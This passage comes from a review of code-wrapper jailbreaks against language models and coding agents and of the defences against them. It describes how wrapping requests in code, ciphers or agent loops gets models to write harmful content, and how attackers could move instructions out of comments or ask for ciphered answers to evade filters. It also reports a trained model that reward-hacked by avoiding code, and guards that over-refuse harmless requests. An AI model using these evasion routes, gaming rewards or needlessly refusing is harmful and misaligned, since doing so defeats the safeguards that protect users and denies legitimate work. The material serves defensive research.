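| Fill in a function | 97% | 79% | 91% | 64% |
| Fill in a missing block | over 99% | 95% | 82% | 73% |

On average, the gap is large when the model has to write a whole program and much smaller when it only has to supply a missing block. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers gave the code models special safety measures for writing programs from descriptions. They cite Meta's technical report on Code Llama, which describes fine-tuning on a proprietary dataset and reports better results than GPT-3.5 in safety tests.

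Ouyang and colleagues also found that the two code models produced 97 empty implementations, in which the model agrees to help but leaves the function blank, compared with 16 from the five general models. They suspect a protective measure that makes answers less harmful.

Limited ability could also explain much of this. The code models have 7 and 13 billion parameters and are probably far smaller than the general models, which the researchers accessed through companies' APIs. A small model might leave a function blank because it can't write the program. This would also explain the shrinking gap, since filling in a missing block with code on either side takes less work than writing a whole program. The study included no general model of similar size, so it can't separate the effects of specialization and size.

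When asked directly for malicious programs, the code models attempted 44% of the tasks and the general models 52%. This fairly small difference makes it somewhat less likely that the code models had a special safety measure. Hiding the purpose in a commit message raised the general models' rate by 36 percentage points but the code models' rate by only 13, and Code Llama's rate fell from 50% to 45%. Perhaps the small code models were less able to follow a prompt that combined an instruction, a message and existing code.

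The two studies of Code Llama don't really contradict each other, because they compared it with different kinds of models. Ren and colleagues found the 70B version more vulnerable than a general model of the same size, while Ouyang and colleagues found the 13B version less vulnerable than much more capable general models. Neither comparison isolates coding skill, but the first at least keeps size constant.

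### The same models inside coding agents

Programmers increasingly use models as coding agents, which can read and change files, run commands and work through a task over many steps. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether running a model as an agent makes it easier to misuse. They sent direct requests for malicious software to seven models, first to the models alone and then inside OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. The requests had no wrapper, so the study tested a related effect rather than the attacks above.

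| Model | Success without agent | Success with agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% |
| o1 | 10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 32% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |

The success rate rose for every model except GPT-4.1. The paper reports an average increase of 1.6 times, which is the average of the seven ratios. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4 times.

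The agents' logs suggest how this happens. A model may refuse at first, which would end an ordinary exchange, but the framework then sends an automatic message telling it to continue. The model may then start to plan, treat the task as an educational demonstration, and fill in the missing parts over the following steps.

GPT-4.1 may be less of an exception than it seems. It agreed to about 35% of the requests inside the agent, close to its success rate without one. But it often asked for clarification instead of writing the program, and nobody replied because the test was fully automatic. An attacker who answered might have succeeded more often.

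Saha and colleagues also gave the agents existing malicious code to complete, in a single file or in a project with several files. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32% of the requests when it started from an empty folder, 88% with a single file and 91% with a full project. For o1, the rates were 23%, 53% and 61%. The tasks differed between settings, so the increases don't measure the effect of existing code alone, but they are large enough to suggest that a half-finished program makes these models much more likely to help.

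The success rate for Llama 3.1 70B fell instead, from 70% to 53% and then 45%, even though the model agreed to more requests in the full projects (85%) than in the empty folder (74%). Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to its trouble finding the gap and fitting new code into an existing program, a limitation that happened to make it less dangerous.

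## Defences and their costs

Defences against these jailbreaks act on the prompt before the model reads it, on the model through training, or on the answer before the user sees it. Any of them can block harmless code or mathematics by mistake, and most add computing time. Papers on these jailbreaks usually report how many attacks a defence stops but do not measure these drawbacks.

### Random edits and paraphrasing

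Some jailbreaks add an algorithmically tuned string to a plain request, and changing a few characters often breaks the string. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly inserts, swaps or overwrites characters in each, and checks the answers. Paraphrasing has a similar purpose: another model rewords the prompt, which should preserve a legitimate request but destroy a tuned string.

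Ren and colleagues tried both defences against the stack version of CodeAttack, along with OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks the answer. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI moderation | 82% | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
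| Random insertions | 82% | 34% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Random swaps | 82% | 52% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Random overwriting | 82% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Random edits never lowered CodeAttack's success rate by more than 4 points, except on GPT-4. CodeAttack does not depend on an exact string that these edits could break. If an edit turns "bread" into "brexd", a model can still infer the word, and a reworded program still describes the same task.

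The drop on GPT-4 probably has little to do with the edits. SmoothLLM decides whether an answer is safe by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal", and Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to include them in its harmful answers. The same search could easily misfire on legitimate code, since Java programs routinely report an "illegal argument". Ren and colleagues tested no harmless prompts and didn't measure the computation needed to run a model on several copies of each prompt.

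Zou and colleagues tested the same kinds of defence against QueryAttack. Random edits lowered its success rate from 82% to between 54% and 66% on GPT-3.5, and from 86% to about 71% on Llama 3.1 8B. They lowered it by at most 6 percentage points on the version of GPT-4 that had been the exception with CodeAttack. Paraphrasing lowered the rate on that model from 92% to 72%, but raised it slightly on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 1.5 Flash still answered at least 94% of the requests under each of these defences.

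### Removing comments

Code wrappers often put their instructions in comments, which a short script can delete. Liang and colleagues did this for three attacks, removing comments and docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) before passing the prompt to the target model.

| Target model | CodeMimicry | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% → 20% | 36% → 8% | 94% → 34% |
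| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% → 22% | 62% → 2% | 48% → 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% → 26% | 44% → 0% | 80% → 58% |

The filter stopped CodeAttack almost completely. CodeAttack uses comments to explain what belongs in the output list. The filter weakened CodeChameleon less on the Llama models, probably because CodeChameleon also gives instructions in ordinary English outside the code. CodeMimicry still succeeded at least 20% of the time, perhaps because class and function names can reveal what a program is for.

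The filter takes almost no computing time, but it could make coding assistants much less useful. Programmers use comments to tell an assistant what they want, so without them it would often have to guess what an unfinished function should do. Liang and colleagues didn't measure this loss or test an attack designed to get past the filter. An attacker could move the description from a comment into a text string, where BreakFun already puts its request.

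### Filters and guard models

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It works well against tuned strings, which look like gibberish, but CodeMimicry's programs are fluent because a language model writes them. Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the average perplexity of plain AdvBench requests, and the attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on their eight target models.

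Llama Guard, which checked the prompt together with the answer, did only slightly better. Attack success rates were still between 76% and 92%. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model (GPT-4o in this test) to check the prompt, reduced them to between 4% and 14%.

GPT-4o was also one of the targets. Without protection, it completed the harmful code for 90% of the requests, but only 12% of the attacks succeeded when another copy of GPT-4o checked the prompts. The model could evidently recognise most of these prompts as harmful when asked to judge them rather than finish a program, which fits the idea that the completion task competes with refusal.

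SelfDefend performed best of the input defences that Liang and colleagues tested, but they did not report how often it refuses harmless code, how much time and expense the second model adds, or how it performs against attacks tuned to get past it. A check that blocks most harmful programs might also block a good deal of legitimate security work.

### Restating a request before answering it

Zou and colleagues' own defence against QueryAttack has the target model restate the query in ordinary language before it responds. For the bread query, the model would first write something like "The user wants to know how to bake bread."

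They used 50 AdvBench requests and let the attack use any of three programming languages:

| Model | No defence | Restating first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 76% |

The paper reports a 74-point drop for Gemini, but its own figures give 64. The average drop on the three models where the defence worked is therefore about 60 points instead of the stated 63.

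Many of the remaining answers weren't clean refusals either, and some attacks that no longer counted as successes may still have produced partly harmful answers. GPT-4's answers, including those that counted as failures, averaged 3.10 out of 5 for harmfulness. If 28% scored 5, the rest averaged about 2.4, well above the minimum of 1.

Restating a request in ordinary language can help only if the model would refuse the plain version. This is probably why the defence failed on GPT-3.5, which answered most ordinary-language requests in the EquaCode experiments.

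Zou and colleagues did not measure how often the defence led the model to refuse harmless queries, or how much extra text the model had to write. Their attacker also did not adapt to the defence. CodeChameleon gives a reason to doubt that the defence would hold up, since models often answered even after writing out the hidden request.

### Transcribing a prompt before judging it

Having a separate judge restate the request avoids this problem, because the judge doesn't have to answer it. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested a version of this idea on BreakFun prompts. Their judge copies out every sentence and piece of quoted text in the prompt, assesses each separately, and flags the whole prompt if any is harmful. If the prompt wrapped a request for instructions on baking bread, the judge would copy "how to bake bread" onto its own line, away from the class definition and the questions about the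 program's output.

They compared this with a plain safety check and with the same step-by-step instructions without the copying. The table shows the share of BreakFun prompts each judge flagged.

| Judge | Plain check | Steps without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 77% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 61% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 64% | 87% |

Copying out the text accounts for most of the improvement. Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, flagged 63% of the same prompts. Three general models of similar or smaller size did much better with suitable instructions.

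Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms in the researchers' tests. With copying, the other judges wrongly flagged 3% to 12% of harmless prompts that sounded suspicious, and at most 1% of ordinary ones, including some with code. The researchers generated these harmless prompts themselves and didn't include any with large class definitions like BreakFun's, which they consider most likely to cause false alarms. Such a test would matter to developers who often send long programs to an assistant.

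The method needs an extra model call for every prompt, and the judge has to repeat the prompt's text before deciding. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas didn't measure the delay this adds or try attacks designed to defeat the judge. They describe the method as a way to study BreakFun, "not a defense".

This defence also suits BreakFun unusually well, because BreakFun leaves the request whole. CodeAttack's queue splits the request into separate words, and a judge that considers "how", "to", "bake" and "bread" one by one has no reason to object to any of them. The judge therefore has to put the request back together before assessing it.

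### Translating code and symbols for a guard

After comparing six mathematical encodings, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called "Inverse Semantic Mapping", in which a moderator model would translate the symbols back into ordinary language and pass the result to a standard guard. They presented it as a concept and did not test its cost or its resistance to adaptive attackers.

The same researchers and several others then built a similar system for *Blind, Not Weak*. Zhang and colleagues asked the target model to restate each request in one or two plain sentences without answering it. A guard screened the restatement, and if it passed, the target answered the original prompt. They tested five guards with two small models that accept images as well as text. The attacks encoded 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways, including set theory, formal logic and CodeAttack. Six of the eleven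 put the request into an image.

Restating requests worked well against the mathematical encodings and most of the others, but CodeAttack's success rate rose from 36% to 52%. The guards had blocked 97% of harmful requests in plain words and 43% of the same requests in CodeAttack's wrapper. After restatement, they blocked only 18% to 27%.

This is puzzling because a faithful restatement would have been a plain request, which the guards almost always blocked. Zhang and colleagues explain that turning code into prose removes the signal that a guard relies on. The restatement may also have left out the disallowed request, since a model could accurately describe a CodeAttack prompt as a request to complete a function.

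Screening both the original text and the restatement undid some of the damage, reducing CodeAttack's success rate to 32%, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives results for one of the two target models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. An attack on a request counts as a success if any of the eleven encodings works.

| Guard | Attack success: guard alone | Restated text | Both texts | Harmless refused: guard alone | Restated text | Both texts |
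|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

Without a guard, the attack success rate was 89% and the model refused 26% of the requests in a benchmark of harmless questions. These questions resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Still, none of the 30 combinations of guard, model and method brought attack success to 40% or below while keeping refusals on the benchmark under 70%.

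Much of the increase came from images, which most of the guards couldn't read until the target model transcribed them. On text alone, restating lowered WildGuard's refusals of harmless requests from 79% to 68%. A company that screens only code and mathematics might therefore refuse fewer harmless requests than the table suggests.

A different drawback is false positives. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests with or without CodeAttack's wrapper, but the wrapper raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 10% to 61%. Some of its success evidently came from flagging the wrapper itself, which isn't much use in a product for programmers.

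With restating, the system called the target model 2.2 times as often and took 1.9 times as long as with a guard alone. Zhang and colleagues also let attackers adapt, which most of these studies did not. They built three attacks against the defence, one of which used feedback to improve its prompts. That attack was 5.4 times as successful with feedback as without it, but none of the three changed the overall trade-off between safety and refusals.

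### How well the screening model has to read

A screening model has to understand a wrapper at least as well as the model it protects does. Otherwise, an attacker can pick an encoding that only the protected model can read. With layered ciphers, for example, a screening model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would have seen little more than scrambled text in prompts that GPT-4o could answer.

Asking the target itself to restate the request closes this gap but requires another call to a large model. CodeAttack's results in *Blind, Not Weak* show that it may not be enough. In many cases the target interpreted the wrapped request well enough to answer it, but its restatements often contained nothing for the guard to flag. A model that can read the code may still fail to identify the question hidden among the data as the important part.

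A larger model might restate such prompts better. Zhang and colleagues tested one ten times as large on nine of the eleven encodings and found the same trade-off, but they left open how it would affect the combined success rate.

### Changing the model's activations

Training can also make the model itself more resistant. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, aim to interrupt a harmful answer inside the model, whatever kind of prompt led to it. Developers start with a model that already refuses plain requests and train it on harmful and harmless text. At chosen layers, they compare the activations of the original model, h_old, with those of the model in training, h_new:

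```
loss on harmful text  = max(0, cosine similarity of h_new and h_old)
loss on harmless text = ‖h_new − h_old‖²
```

Training minimises two losses, one on harmful text and one on harmless text. The first reaches zero when the new activations no longer point in the same direction as the old ones, which deprives the model of the internal state it needs to continue. It may then break off or produce nonsense. The second keeps the activations close to their original values, which protects the model's normal abilities.

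The method doesn't depend on recognising a wrapper. A bread recipe should produce partly similar activations whether it is written into a function body or as ordinary prose, because the subject is the same. Training that disrupts the activations for one version therefore has some chance of disrupting them for the other.

Liang and colleagues found that circuit breakers reduced CodeMimicry's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 90% to 8%. Representation bending, a related method, reduced it to 38%. In their plots of the activations, prompts that had previously succeeded moved closer to the ones the model refused.

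Circuit breakers add no computing time after training. The main risk is that they make the model worse at harmless tasks, and the second loss guards against that only if the harmless text includes enough code. Liang and colleagues didn't report how well the changed models wrote ordinary programs. They also tested these methods on only one small open model and didn't design a new attack to get past them.

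### Training on examples and reasoning

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse the attack. Liang and colleagues wrote ten CodeMimicry prompts for each of 50 harmful requests and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these 500 prompts and 100 harmless pieces of code. On 50 other requests, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 62%.

The improvement is modest, but the training set was small. Ten versions of the same request provide less variety than ten different requests, and a company could train on far more requests and far more versions of each. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred examples won't close the gap between code and ordinary language. Liang and colleagues included the harmless code to limit excessive refusals but didn't measure whether it did.

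They also tried two methods for models that reason before answering, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Attack | Original model | SafeChain | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | 92% | 94% | 42% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 90% | 86% | 4% |
| PAIR | 82% | 64% | 8% |

SafeChain trains a model on safe examples of reasoning, while SafePath intervenes at the start of the reasoning. SafePath nearly stopped AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR, which attack in ordinary language, but CodeMimicry, which uses code, still succeeded against it 42% of the time. Safety training can therefore look very effective against attacks in ordinary language and still leave a large weakness to attacks in code.

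### Safety training for programming

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training coding models to avoid writing insecure programs and to refuse help with cyberattacks. The model learns to begin each reply with a short safety analysis and then either answer or decline.

The first stage trains the model on examples of reasoning that cites relevant safety rules. If a user asks for code that loads a settings file, the reasoning might mention the danger of trusting the file's contents and recommend a safer loading function. The researchers keep only examples whose final answers pass automatic checks.

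The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Under an early version of the rewards, the model learned to avoid writing code, because a reply with no code contains no security flaws and could score well. Liu and colleagues changed the rule so that, on tasks about secure programming, safe code earned a full point and a refusal without code earned 0.8. They still rewarded refusals because refusing is better than writing a dangerous program.

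To prevent excessive caution, the training also included basic questions about computer security. A judge model checked whether the replies were appropriate and treated needless refusals as inappropriate. Ordinary programming problems, scored by running the code, helped preserve the model's skill.

The training data contained about 93,000 unsafe requests, 27,000 single-message jailbreak prompts and 6,500 jailbreak prompts spread over several messages. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting model, PurpCode-32B, is safer on cybersecurity tests than OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They also report fewer unnecessary refusals than before the training, both in general and in cybersecurity, with no loss of coding ability. The team won the defenders' prize in Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge.

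These results make it plausible that a coding model can become safer without refusing more harmless work. However, PurpCode's rules cover only insecure programs and cyberattacks, while a code wrapper can hold a request about any subject. A model trained this way might well recognise a request for malicious software inside an unfinished class and still answer a question about fraud hidden the same way. Extending the method to other subjects would require new rules and, where there is no automatic check like running code, more reliance on judge models.

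### Screening the answer

An output filter has an advantage over a prompt filter because models answer many wrapped requests in ordinary language. For example, a usable bread recipe has to mention flour and an oven, even if the request for it was disguised as code.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten jailbreaks, including CodeChameleon. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. Without a filter, CodeChameleon succeeded against GPT-4o 71% of the time. The table shows how often each filter flagged the prompts, how often it flagged the answers, and how often it flagged neither. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests flagged and the time per sample.

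| Filter | Prompts | Answers | Neither | Harmless flagged | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 0% | – | 100% | 12% | 41 |
| OpenAI o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% | 7 |

OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard caught far more of the answers to CodeChameleon's prompts than the prompts themselves. The scrambled words in the prompts hindered both filters, and checking the answers largely avoided this problem. The reasoning model o3 did well on both prompts and answers, but it cost about one cent per sample and took several seconds.

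PromptGuard's perfect score on prompts is meaningless because it also flagged every harmless request. InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon prompt but only about 47% of harmful requests in plain words, so it may have detected the template rather than the harm. The harmless requests were also all in plain words, so the results don't show how many harmless programs it would block.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tested can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier work may have overestimated the practical danger. This seems fair for CodeChameleon, but a company has to choose a filter before it knows which attack is coming, and the attacks in the study weren't designed to evade these filters.

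CodeMimicry shows that screening answers can also fail. Llama Guard checked its prompts and answers together and still missed most of them on every target model. The two studies used the filter differently, but the form of the answers may also have contributed. CodeMimicry's answers appear inside functions, and surrounding code can make a judge miss harmful content, as it did with CodeAttack. Extracting the text from a program before screening would be an easy improvement to test.

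Companies can also train filters for their own models. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Xin and colleagues' six filters did not include them.

An attacker who knows about an output filter can ask for the answer in code or a cipher. The filter then has to decode the text, just as a prompt filter does. Mainly weaker models lose track of a task when they reply in cipher, so this evasion should become more practical as models improve.
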